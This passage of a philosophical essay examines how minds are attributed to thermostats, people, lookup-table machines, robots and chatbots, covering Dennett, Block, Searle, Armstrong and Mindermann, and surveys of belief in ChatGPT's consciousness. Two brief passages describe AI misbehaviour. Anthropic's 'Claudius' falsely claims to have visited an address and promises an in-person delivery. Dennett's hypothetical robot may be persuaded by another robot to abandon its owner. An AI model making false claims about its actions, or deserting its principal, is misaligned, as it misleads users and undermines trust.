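- She wants to do anything except what the policy dictates, and she always fails.

These correspond to the indifferent, competent and bungling thermostats. On a sensible account, she wants to get to work, believes the bus is coming and is bad at checking websites. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account is much longer than the silly ones, because it has to separate what she wants from what she gets wrong. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the strength of this effect in each person. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

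Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the case is a conjecture. They also point out that thinkers have failed for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality. That failure is weak evidence, since none of them had a complete record of anybody's behaviour.

Another result does not depend on the conjecture. Whatever the sensible account is, we can reverse both of its components, so that the person hates everything she was said to want and chooses what she hates. The reversed account fits her behaviour equally well and is about as long. So even if the sensible account were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple.

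Even a small difference in length between two accounts can matter. On the standard way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of length halves an account's probability, so an account that is 10 bits shorter would be 1,024 times as probable. But which account is shorter depends on the programming language, and an observer can't learn from someone's behaviour which language to use. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

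People nevertheless judge one another's desires and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation. Dennett's list of basic desires and Stich's idea that people measure others against themselves are both assumptions of this kind.

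### Any behaviour can be the best one

Armstrong and Mindermann hold the agent's surroundings fixed and let its rationality vary. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, do roughly the reverse. They assume that the system acts as well as it possibly could, and vary the world it believes it is in. Their framework has four parts:

1. The system receives an input and produces an output at each time step. An observer knows how it would respond to any sequence of inputs, including how often if it responds at random.
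2. The observer imagines an environment that receives the system's outputs and sends it inputs. This is what the system "believes", and it need not resemble the real environment.
3. At each step, the imagined environment may also register a success, which the system can't detect. What counts as a success is what the system "wants".
4. The observer may attribute this combined state of belief and goal if no other behaviour would have a higher probability of achieving at least one success.

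In this framework, a mistake in planning can also be described as a false belief. An observer could say that the thermostat wants to avoid 20 degrees but believes that heating cools a room and that rooms warm up without heating. The observer would then have to say that the thermostat attributes readings that contradict these beliefs to chance.

Every system, whether a stone or a person, has at least one interpretation of this kind, because the observer can always imagine an environment in which the system never succeeds. No action would improve its chances there, so whatever it does is optimal.

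An observer might therefore also require an imagined environment in which the system's behaviour is the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues call such behaviour specifiable, and show that the specifiable systems are exactly the deterministic ones, which never act at random.

In one half of the proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo construct an environment that tests the system. The environment sends random inputs and gives a 75 percent chance of success at every step, as long as the system sticks exactly to its actual behaviour. After one deviation, success becomes impossible. A thermostat that never deviates is certain to succeed eventually. One that first deviates at the third step has had three chances, so it fails with probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64. Any deviation lowers the chance of success, so only the thermostat's actual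 behaviour is optimal.

The other half concerns systems that act at random. A device that tosses a coin to choose between two strategies can't be uniquely best, because its chance of success is the average of theirs. If one strategy succeeds 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, the device succeeds 50 percent of the time and would do better by always using the first. If the strategies are equally good, the device only matches them.

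The proof assumes that the system could have behaved in any way at all. McGregor and colleagues give the exception of a driver who wants to leave the motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his chance of success is p(1 − p). This is highest when p is one half, so he does best by tossing a coin at each exit.

Even how a system updates its beliefs is partly up to the observer. In another example, a system has a 90 percent chance of having already succeeded. If it has, one action would bring a second success. If it hasn't, a different action would bring the first. Only one success counts, so the system should take the second action. An observer can say that it updates its beliefs on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. She can also attribute to it a slightly different environment, in which success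 occurs at most once, and say that it updates only on what it has observed.

### Agent or device

These results are awkward for anyone who hopes to detect agents by watching them. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had proposed a test of this kind. They describe a *device* by how it responds to its inputs and an *agent* by the goal it pursues, and then calculate how probable each class makes the observed behaviour. If D is the probability given a device, G is the probability given an agent, and q is how probable the observer thought an agent was beforehand, then Bayes' rule gives:

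P(agent | behaviour) = qG / (qG + (1 − q)D)

Orseau and colleagues set q to one half. They tried the test on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agents each want to reach one balloon, and the devices choose a direction from the kind of cell in front and their last move. In one run the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. D is about 13 in a billion and G about 12 in a million, so the path is some 944 times as probable if the triangle is an agent. What the observer should conclude still depends on q:

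| Probability of an agent beforehand | Probability of an agent afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 99.1 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 percent |

The list of goals is also an assumption. Orseau and colleagues give each of the four balloons equal weight. An observer who considered 4,000 goals equally likely would give the magenta balloon a thousandth of that weight, and if none of the extra goals fitted the path, the 944 to 1 advantage would disappear.

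The observer's definition of an agent can matter even more. In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the result favours a device by about a trillion to one. If agents may occasionally change their goals, it favours an agent by about 700 trillion to one. The test also has only two possible answers, agent or device, so it gives one of them even when neither fits. It classified a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps as a device with 92 percent probability.

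McGregor and colleagues regard their theorem as a challenge to this approach. Any deterministic device is also the perfect agent for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving such goals off the list. They also omit "avoid walls", so when the triangle follows the walls, the test can't assign it the goal that an onlooker would probably suggest.

The test still has some use despite this challenge. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, only reacts to the position, but a mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of numbers. "It wants to win at go" is much shorter, so it does well by the compression criterion. The environment that McGregor and colleagues use in their proof does badly, because it has to contain a complete copy of the behaviour it tests and so doesn't shorten the description.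 Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge", since its rule and its goal are about equally short to state.

### What the proofs leave open

Nobody can infer a mind from behaviour without adding assumptions, at least on accounts that separate what a system wants from how well it pursues it. Some attributions may still be better than others. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework offers no way to rank them, but they doubt that explaining a real agent by its belief that it must act exactly as it does would often be useful.

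Dennett's condition for excluding the lectern, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes to interpretationists more generally, also rules out the emptiest attributions. It helps us decide whether to attribute a mind at all, but is less help in deciding *which* mind to attribute, because describing the thermostat as competent yields the same predictions as describing it as bungling, and takes about the same number of words.

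Philosophers can draw opposite conclusions from the same mathematics. Armstrong and Mindermann write, as a realist would, of a "true decomposition" that observers can't identify. McGregor and colleagues think taking the intentional stance is a choice, so they count it as a strength of their framework that it permits many attributions. A protocol theorist who accepts the no-further-fact reading has to go beyond McGregor and colleagues and deny that the competent and bungling thermostats differ at all, since every protocol works equally well on both.

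Davidson's comparison with temperature scales gives some support to that denial. Anders Celsius's original scale ran backwards, with water boiling at 0 and freezing at 100, but the people who used it agreed with us about how hot things were. Likewise, the bungling thermostat may be the competent one described in reversed terms, with "wants" and "avoids" swapped, and "succeeds" and "fails" swapped to match. This seems right for a thermostat but is much less plausible for Alice, because people who wanted to please her would need to know whether she hoped to win.

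The accounts also predict different effects of altering the system. If the bungling thermostat has a desire and a separate fault that reverses its choices, repairing the fault should make it drive the room away from 20 degrees. A technician could open the case and look for such a fault. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest something similar for Alice. They write two short programs for her. One estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she will probably win; the other uses Bob's behaviour and calls if she will probably lose. Anyone who could read the program would know what she wanted, provided labels such as "cards" and "chance of winning" meant what they appear to mean. A brain has no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to interpret its states to read Alice's desires from them.

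## Whether inner workings matter

A technician might open a thermostat's case to find out whether it works well or badly. Some philosophers think a system's inner workings also matter to whether it has thoughts at all, because treating it as a thinker could predict its behaviour perfectly even if it had none. Their arguments, which don't depend on whether the system has experience, concern how it produces its behaviour, where its states get their meaning, and who is doing the predicting.

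### Aunt Bertha in a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that can hold an hour's conversation as well as a person but has "the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having thought or reason, not cleverness. The machine therefore differs from the zombies in debates about consciousness, which are supposed to lack only experience.

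Block argues against an improved version of the Turing test. In the original, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if she can't tell which is which. Block thinks judges are unreliable. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock replies, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A judge could also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine that really thinks because its style is mechanical. Asking her whether the machine is intelligent would make the test circular as a definition of intelligence. So Block drops the judge's verdict and considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He grants, for the sake of argument, that someone can define "sensibly" without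 mentioning minds.

To build the machine, a huge team of programmers lists every remark that could open the conversation and writes one sensible reply to each. They then list everything the other person could type after each reply, answer each of those, and continue until the resulting tree of sentences covers an hour of conversation. To keep the replies consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. In conversation, the machine finds the latest remark on its current branch and prints the reply that follows it.

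The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything that anyone could type within the hour.
2. All it does is look up sentences, which is not thinking.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for thinking, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

One objection to the second premise is that every computer's intelligence comes from its programmers. Block replies that if engineers built a machine that learned and solved problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is her own however much her parents did to produce it. But when his machine makes a pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun for that conversation. He compares the machine to a man called Jones, who seems brilliant when he plays two grandmasters at once, until people learn that he copies each one's moves on the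 other's board. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent even if no programmer had written the tree and it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, because what the machine does is so simple.

He doesn't require thinkers to work as people do. Martians who behaved like us but processed information quite differently would still be intelligent. He rules out one kind of inner process without saying which kinds qualify, so he claims much less than Fodor, who wanted a separate inner cause for each belief.

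Block extends the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. An intelligent creature could have eyes that register only a grid of black and white dots, so it could see only a finite number of things in a lifetime. In principle, programmers could list these too, and build a robot that chooses every action by looking it up.

This is awkward for Dennett's thesis that anything predictable enough from the intentional stance is a believer, because anyone who works out what Aunt Bertha believes and wants will predict the machine's replies very well. Dennett also can't say that the real believer includes an operator somewhere else, as he might about Stich's Martian puppets, because the programmers finished their work before the conversation began and none of them hears the questions.

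### How large the table would be

Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If the other person can make any of these 10¹⁵ remarks at each turn, the tree must contain 10¹⁵ replies to her first remark, 10³⁰ to her second, and so on.

| Remarks the machine can answer | Replies in the tree | Comparison |
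|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | |
| 2 | 10³⁰ | |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ | More than the atoms in the earth (about 10⁵⁰) |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | More than the atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰) |
| 50 (an hour's conversation) | 10⁷⁵⁰ | |

Block's own total is 10¹⁵⁰⁰, for a cruder machine that stores every whole conversation separately. Even the smaller figures are too low, because people can also type nonsense and spelling mistakes, and the machine has to reply sensibly to those. Block suggests limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has only 850 words. But even with a million possible remarks at each turn, the tree would need more replies by the fourteenth remark than there are atoms in the observable universe.

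So nobody could build the machine, but Block answers that nobody needs to, because the view he is attacking is about what intelligence *is*. A rhombus refutes the definition of a square as a figure with four equal sides, even if nobody has ever drawn one. A defender could say the view is a law of psychology instead of a definition. Block replies that the obstacle to building the machine comes from physics. If matter were infinitely divisible, the whole tree might fit inside a head, and human psychology could be exactly as it is now.

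This is a good answer to Dennett's thesis about what being a believer consists in, but it doesn't weaken the evidence reading, on which success is only evidence of a mind. Because the machine is impossible, someone who has had a long conversation, saying whatever came into her head, can be sure that she wasn't talking to a lookup table. Whatever produced the replies must have worked them out from a much smaller store of information, so she has learned something about its inner workings from its behaviour.

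Responding to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978, Dennett proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly *without* an exponential explosion in the search for replies. Block correctly points out that this is a condition on inner processes, so accepting it means accepting his conclusion. He also finds the definition ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion until the conversation ends, a large enough table could qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because human brains may also only postpone it.

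Dennett can concede the point without abandoning real patterns. The only thing that changes inside Block's machine during a conversation is its place in the tree. A program that translated that place into Bertha's current beliefs would need a theory of how her beliefs change as people talk to her, so the program would have to work out her beliefs itself. By Millhouse's criterion, the machine would therefore have Bertha's beliefs to a much lower degree than a system whose states are simpler to interpret.

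### Changing Bertha's mind

Levin has more evidence to use than someone who looks only at outward behaviour, because his protocols include rewiring. Suppose that Bertha's nephew has moved to Leeds. If someone tells the real Bertha, she will take the news into account whenever she talks about him afterwards. Telling the machine works just as well, because the programmers foresaw the remark. But someone who tried to add the information by rewiring the machine would have to rewrite every reply that depends on the nephew's address, on an astronomical number of branches, whereas a neuroscientist who knew enough might be able to alter all of these replies in Bertha with one modest change to her brain.

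The scale of persuadability doesn't capture this difference. The most efficient way to influence either Bertha or the machine is to talk to them, so the machine would rank alongside human beings. To distinguish the two, Levin would have to compare how all the interventions work, including the inefficient ones.

He may not want to separate them. Bongard and Levin list "Intelligent/Faking it" among the distinctions they think technology is undermining, and cite systems that seem to pass Turing tests. Block's machine is a good reason to keep the distinction in at least some cases. An investigator who could look inside the machine could draw the distinction without a complete theory of intelligence.

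### The room and the thirsty lawn

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues that no program is sufficient for understanding. He imagines himself in a room with a set of rules, in English, for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea that the story is about a man who ordered a hamburger. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

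A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

That answer isn't decisive. Searle will say he doesn't know if someone asks him in English whether the man in the story ate the hamburger, but he will answer correctly if asked in Chinese. A predictor using the intentional stance would attribute the belief about the hamburger to whoever is answering in Chinese, and not to Searle. He thinks this begs the question, and it does if the dispute is about whether successful prediction is enough for belief. But he has shown only that running the program doesn't make *him* understand Chinese. *Intentionality and Computationalism* rejects his conclusion and maintains that the Turing test is still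 an adequate test of intentionality.

Searle treats behaviour as some evidence of a mind. If a robot behaved just like a person, he would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to attribute mental states to it, until he learned that it was running a program. Similarly, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he says he is convinced that his dog has a mind both because it behaves appropriately and because its eyes, ears and skin are so like his own.

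In the same book, he distinguishes between three ways of attributing intentionality:

- **Intrinsic:** "I am thirsty" attributes a state to the speaker that really is about something, because thirst includes a desire to drink.
- **As-if:** "My lawn is thirsty" is a metaphor. The lawn has no intentionality, but it lacks water, as a thirsty person does.
- **Derived:** the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really does mean "I am very thirsty", but only because French speakers use it that way.

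The distinction doesn't depend on feelings, although thirst is also a feeling. The commuter's belief about the bus would be intrinsic, the automatic door's "knowledge" would be as-if, and the meaning of "8.10" in the timetable would be derived. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle thinks the intentionality of language rests on the more basic intentionality of the mind and brain.

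Searle insists that the line between mental and non-mental systems can't depend on the observer, because anyone could then treat people as mindless and hurricanes as minds. Dennett can agree without accepting intrinsic intentionality. Anyone may treat a hurricane as wanting to reach Florida, but they will predict its path less accurately than a meteorologist does.

### A vending machine in Panama

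Dennett denies that anything has intrinsic intentionality, people included. His example is the "two-bitser", the part of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a state that means roughly "US quarter here". It makes a mistake if it goes into the same state for a worthless metal disc.

Suppose someone ships the device to Panama. Ordinary vending machines can't distinguish US quarters from the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984, because American mints struck both from the same stock. A local drinks company chooses the device because it accepts quarter-balboas. The same state now means "quarter-balboa here", and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the device has changed. Dennett thinks that if the device had arrived in Panama by accident, its state would have meant nothing until someone found a use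 for it.

Searle and Fodor could accept this, because they think that machines have only derived intentionality. Dennett's next example is meant to show that people are no different. A man wants to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until the year 2401, and builds a robot to protect the capsule. While he sleeps, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and negotiate with other robots on its own. It may adopt projects that he never imagined, and another robot may even persuade it to abandon him. If the robot's states still have only derived meaning because he designed it to serve his interests, then the same is true of people's states, since on the biologist Richard Dawkins's account natural selection designed people as survival machines for their genes. Dennett concludes that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper.

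Dennett also concludes that there may be no fact about exactly what a state means. Many animals, from fish to humans, have visual mechanisms that respond to vertical symmetry. In nature, a symmetrical shape is usually another animal facing the viewer. The mechanism's signal could therefore mean "symmetrical pattern", "someone is looking at you" or "predator, rival or mate". Biologists can say which reading makes best sense of what the mechanism does for the animal, but he thinks there is no deeper fact.

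His argument works against anyone who says that artefacts can't have original intentionality because someone designed them. Searle has a different reason. He accepts that a manufactured machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and only denies that running a program could provide them. The weakness of his position is that he describes these powers only as the power to produce mental states, so an investigator has little to look for except similarity to a brain.

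Dennett's use of "derived" is also open to question. The French sentence gets its meaning from people who already mean something, but natural selection has no meaning to pass on. Evolution explains why people have kidneys, but the kidneys still do their own filtering. The two-bitser's mistakes matter only to the people who use it, whereas the commuter's mistake about the bus leaves her standing in the rain. A realist can agree with Dennett that the meaning of a state depends on its use, and add that some systems use their own states for their own benefit.

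Levin's interest in inner workings doesn't help determine which coin the two-bitser's state represents. Cutting a wire or inserting a coin has the same effect in Panama as in Ohio, and the device's outward behaviour doesn't settle the question either. Dennett's strategy does better because it begins with a system's situation and purpose. Levin could include these in a protocol too, since an engineer who repairs the device has to know which coins it should accept. But Levin would then be relying on facts about the people who use the device as well as on how it responds to interventions.

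### Who takes the stance?

The Panamanian company can give the two-bitser's state a meaning because the people who run it have purposes of their own. If minds depended on stances in the same way, there would be a regress:

1. A system has a mind only if someone takes a stance towards it.
2. Taking a stance is a mental act, because it involves expecting things and wanting to predict or influence them.
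3. So anyone who takes a stance has a mind.
4. By the first step, she has a mind only if someone takes a stance towards her, and that person needs an interpreter too.
5. So the series of interpreters goes on for ever, returns to its starting point, or ends with a mind that no stance confers.

If having a mind depends on someone taking a stance toward you, that person must have a mind too, which depends on someone else's stance, and so on. The series can't be endless, because there haven't been enough people. It can't be a circle either, because two people can't give each other minds this way, just as two penniless people can't become rich by lending each other ten pounds. So someone must have a mind that doesn't depend on any stance, and if one person does, other people presumably do too. Bennett notes in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that critics have attacked, often intemperately,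 the idea that intentionality is rooted in a stance people are free to adopt or not.

Dennett can reject the first step. For him, a believer is a system whose behavior the intentional strategy *would* predict, so the commuter can have beliefs without anyone predicting her. This stops the regress, but the definition is still circular, because it explains belief by a strategy that consists in attributing beliefs.

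Dennett can avoid the circle by treating taking a stance as another real pattern. When a chess player attacks the computer's queen, the shortest good description of what she is doing may be that she expects the computer to move it. That description is available even if nobody ever gives it, just as the squares in frame A would make the frame compressible even if nobody looked. This is a good reply, but it makes facts about who interprets whom independent of anyone's interpretation, which is a degree of realism Dennett can accept.

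This is harder for Levin to accept if he holds the no-further-fact reading. A protocol succeeds only relative to an aim. Turning the thermostat's dial succeeded because the householder wanted a cooler bedroom. On this reading, her wanting this must consist in the success of protocols that people might use on her. But those protocols succeed only relative to those people's aims, which must be explained in the same way, and so on without end. Levin can stop this regress by accepting that she wanted a cooler bedroom regardless of which protocols would work on her, but then he has to give up the reading.

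The idea that an organism's parts observe one another suggests another way to stop the regress of interpreters. Bongard and Levin judge a part's way of treating its neighbours by the adaptive advantage it brings, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The reply needs this standard, because without it two cells that interpret each other would each count as an interpreter only because the other treated it as one, and a system that interpreted itself would count only because it treated itself as one. Given the standard, there is a fact about whether a cell has responded well to its neighbour's signal, because responding well helps the cell or its relatives to leave more descendants. But that is a fact about the cell, and it holds whether or not anyone proposes a way of dealing with the cell.

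The series of interpreters doesn't need a sharp beginning, either. Children learn French from French speakers, but that line doesn't go back for ever, because French developed gradually from Latin. Interpreters could likewise have developed from creatures that hardly interpreted anything. In *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, Dennett explains how this is possible. A critic complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, something could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks Darwin discovered exactly this, and that Alan Turing made a similar discovery about computers, which can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

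Deriving human meaning from natural selection still risks circularity. Dennett says that what people's states mean depends on what natural selection "chose" them for, but he also says that every claim about what an organ is for depends on taking the intentional stance towards evolution. If functions existed only because people took that stance, people's thoughts would get their meaning from functions that depend on people's thoughts about evolution. To avoid this, he needs the stance to reveal something that was already there, and he does argue that biologists who stopped talking about purposes would miss a real pattern. Animals with better lungs were leaving more offspring long before anyone thought about what lungs were for.

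## Attributing minds to robots and language models

Robots and language models are good test cases because people readily attribute minds to them, even though these systems did not evolve and work very differently inside from any animal. Most experiments so far have measured how common such attributions are, not whether they are useful or true.

### Is the robot cheating?

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed people photographs of 34 scenes featuring a humanoid robot called iCub. In one scene, iCub is playing cards with a man. When he looks away, the robot leans towards his cards and then sits back. For each scene, participants moved a slider between a mechanical description (iCub was unbalanced for a moment) and a mental one (it was trying to cheat), on a scale from 0 for wholly mechanical to 100 for wholly mental.

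The 106 participants, all Italian speakers, averaged 41. Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards the robot, because the average was significantly above 0. That test is easy to pass, since nobody could score below 0 and any mental answers would raise the average above it. A more informative result is that participants who were unfamiliar with robots tended to push the slider towards one end or the other, so their average combines many firm answers of both kinds.

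Average scores ranged from 10 to 78 depending on the scene. In the published scores, the 11 scenes with one person averaged 54, and the 21 with nobody averaged 35. The person may not have caused this difference, because the descriptions also varied from scene to scene. But since the robot was the same in every scene, the differences in scores can't reflect differences in its mind, and people's answers are poor evidence about whether it has one.

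Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, complains that questionnaires like this one measure only half of the intentional stance. Someone who takes Dennett's stance also assumes that the system acts rationally on its beliefs and desires, and none of the questions tests whether participants assume that. Suppose a robotic vacuum cleaner's battery light comes on, and two observers agree that it wants to recharge and believes that its dock is in the kitchen. One expects it to do whatever is most sensible. The other thinks it follows a fixed rule of turning towards whichever room it believes the dock is in. Both predict that it will head for the kitchen. But if a bin is blocking the dock, the first may expect it to look for a way round, while the second may expect it to keep bumping into the bin.

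Datteri calls the second observer's attitude a "mentalistic design stance" and suspects that ordinary people often take it towards robots. That seems plausible, and it matters in practice because a pedestrian about to step in front of a self-driving car needs to know more than that the car "wants" to avoid her. Datteri also doubts that the mechanical descriptions are free of mental content. Saying that iCub "tracked" a girl's hand arguably implies that something inside the robot represents where the hand is.

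He suggests adapting a 1995 experiment with 12-month-old infants. György Gergely and colleagues showed one group a ball that curved round an obstacle to reach its destination. Another group saw the ball take the same path with nothing in its way. Both groups then saw the ball with no obstacle. Infants from the first group were more surprised by the curved path than by a straight one, even though they had seen the curved path before. Apparently they expected the ball to take the shortest route available. A version with adults and robots would improve on the slider, but it would not distinguish between the two observers of the vacuum cleaner, because "go straight unless something is in the way" is also a fixed rule.

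### Ratings of ChatGPT

In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people rate minds on two separate dimensions, agency (capacities such as planning and reasoning) and experience (sensations and emotions). People's ratings of chatbots divide in the same way. For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states from 1 to 100. Ratings averaged 59 for states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and 12 for states related to experience, such as fear and happiness.

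In 2023, Colombatto and Fleming asked an American sample of 300 people directly about ChatGPT's consciousness for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024). Sixty-seven percent gave it at least some possibility of conscious experience, and attributions rose with how often people used such tools, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. The figure was 57 percent in the 2024 sample of 410, and 74 percent in a Polish survey of 1,736 people, *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*

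These percentages count everyone who chose a number above 1 on a scale from 1 to 100, so a 2 counts as much as a 95. Half the participants in the 2024 sample chose 6 or less, so "most people think ChatGPT might be conscious" is true only if "might" is very weak. Asking about belief gives a lower figure. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin 2026) cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious.

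Even when people answer sincerely, their answers may not depend on the features that would make a system conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a chatbot's emotional language and remarks about its own thinking affected people's judgements more than how much it seemed to know. The same cue made some people more inclined to call it conscious and others less. *The Embodied Hijack* reports a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs and goals to systems they acknowledge have none.

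The 2024 experiment also tested whether attributions change what people do. Participants had to say which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answer after seeing advice presented as ChatGPT's. Colombatto and colleagues had copied this advice from people who did the task earlier and were right 62 percent of the time. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took the advice more often, while those who attributed more experience to it took the advice slightly less often. Participants were right 63 percent of the time both before and after seeing the advice.

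A protocol theorist would say that the attribution here led people to adopt a protocol (taking the advice) that did not benefit them. Measuring whether an attribution succeeds means comparing predictions about a system with what it does, which requires deciding what the system is.

### The model, the conversation and the character

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developers usually train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. When someone talks to ChatGPT, "it" could refer to several things. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the options the philosopher David Chalmers considers: the trained model, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" of the model spread across several machines, and a thread, the sequence of steps that produces one conversation.

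Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to a conversation thread. For example, Anna might tell a chatbot that she is vegetarian on the same afternoon that Ben tells it he eats steak every night. If the believer is the trained model, it has either no belief about its user's diet or millions of conflicting ones. If the believer is a computer in a data centre, its beliefs change every fraction of a second as it switches between customers, and Anna's next message may go to a different computer anyway. But we can predict very well what will happen in Anna's conversation by assuming that the chatbot believes she is vegetarian. By Dennett's standard, the conversation is therefore a better candidate for the believer than the model or the computer.

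Some beliefs are better attributed to the model than to a single conversation. Nearly every conversation with the same model will treat Paris as the capital of France, so it is simpler to attribute that belief once, to the model, than to each conversation separately. Some products also carry notes from one conversation to the next, and then the useful unit for attributing beliefs is the series of conversations that share those notes.

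Chalmers says only that these entities have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". The prefix lets people discuss what a chatbot believes for practical purposes without settling whether it has real beliefs. Congdon objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether the beliefs are real. A still more cautious proposal is to take the intentional stance towards a single conversation because it is useful, without assuming anything about a lasting self behind it. Both proposals concern almost the same unit, but Chalmers treats it as an entity, while the more cautious proposal treats it only as something users model.

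On Levin's scale, the model and the conversation are far apart. Anna can change the rest of her conversation by giving the chatbot a reason, which puts the conversation alongside human beings. Nothing she types alters the trained model. Its developers can change it by training it again, which puts it closer to an animal, or by editing its numbers directly, which puts it closer to a clock. How persuadable "ChatGPT" is therefore depends on whether the name refers to the model or the conversation.

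**Role play.** Another candidate is the character a chatbot plays. Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. In a passage Shevlin quotes, they say this lets people use words such as "belief" and "desire" "without falling into the trap of anthropomorphism". Viewers already treat Donald Duck this way. Shanahan and colleagues offer this mainly as a helpful way to think, and Shevlin distinguishes it from the stronger view that language models only role-play and have no mental states.

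Role play makes sense of some odd behaviour by language models. Anthropic once had a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending business in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and announced that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anyone who took this as a sincere intention would have expected a delivery, but it is unsurprising as a line for a character who runs a shop.

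Shevlin has two objections to the stronger view. The first is that users will struggle to remember that the chatbot is only playing a character, because the makers of companion apps design them to make people forget. That may well be true, but it is about users, not about whether chatbots have beliefs. His second objection is more serious. An actor's intentions explain why her character sounds angry, and an author's mind explains why the characters in a novel behave believably. If nothing behind the chatbot's character has a mind, something else must explain why the character is consistent.

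One explanation is that the model combines patterns from its training text, whose authors did have minds. Shevlin compares this to the Surrealists' game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a drawing or story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. He thinks the comparison suits early models, which drifted from one voice to another. It suits current assistants less well, because they keep one personality while they take in new information, search the web and work with other programs.

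Shevlin is right that something in the system has to produce this consistency, but it need not be an actor with beliefs of its own, because the character itself might be the believer. Unlike Donald Duck, the character responds to situations that nobody drew or wrote in advance, so it could be a real pattern in Dennett's sense. But characters come and go too easily to be the best candidates. Suppose Anna asks the chatbot to play a pirate who thinks the earth is flat. She can predict the pirate's speeches by attributing that belief to him. If she interrupts the game to ask about a flight from London to Tokyo, though, the reply will probably assume that the earth is round. To predict both the speeches and this reply, she has to attribute to whatever is playing the pirate a belief that the earth is round and a willingness to play him. The conversation as a whole therefore supports more predictions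 than the character does, which favours Chalmers's answer.

### When the predictions hold

Treating a chatbot as an assistant that knows a great deal and wants to help predicts much of what it does. *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) gives everyday examples. Users ask whether the system knows how to do something, explain an error by saying that it has confused two things, and work out what it expects them to type next. They could not do any of this by calculating the effect of billions of numbers. Physics works better for some other tasks, such as landing a rover on Mars.

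Fodor's argument from success seems to apply to chatbots too. If attributing beliefs and desires to chatbots predicts their behavior well, and for the same reason that it does with people, then chatbots probably have inner states of that kind. Many people reply that a language model "just" predicts the next word. Shevlin rightly answers that this describes the model at one level, and that descriptions at other levels can also be true. Neuroscientists hope to describe everything that happens in a person's brain, but they don't conclude from this that she has no beliefs.

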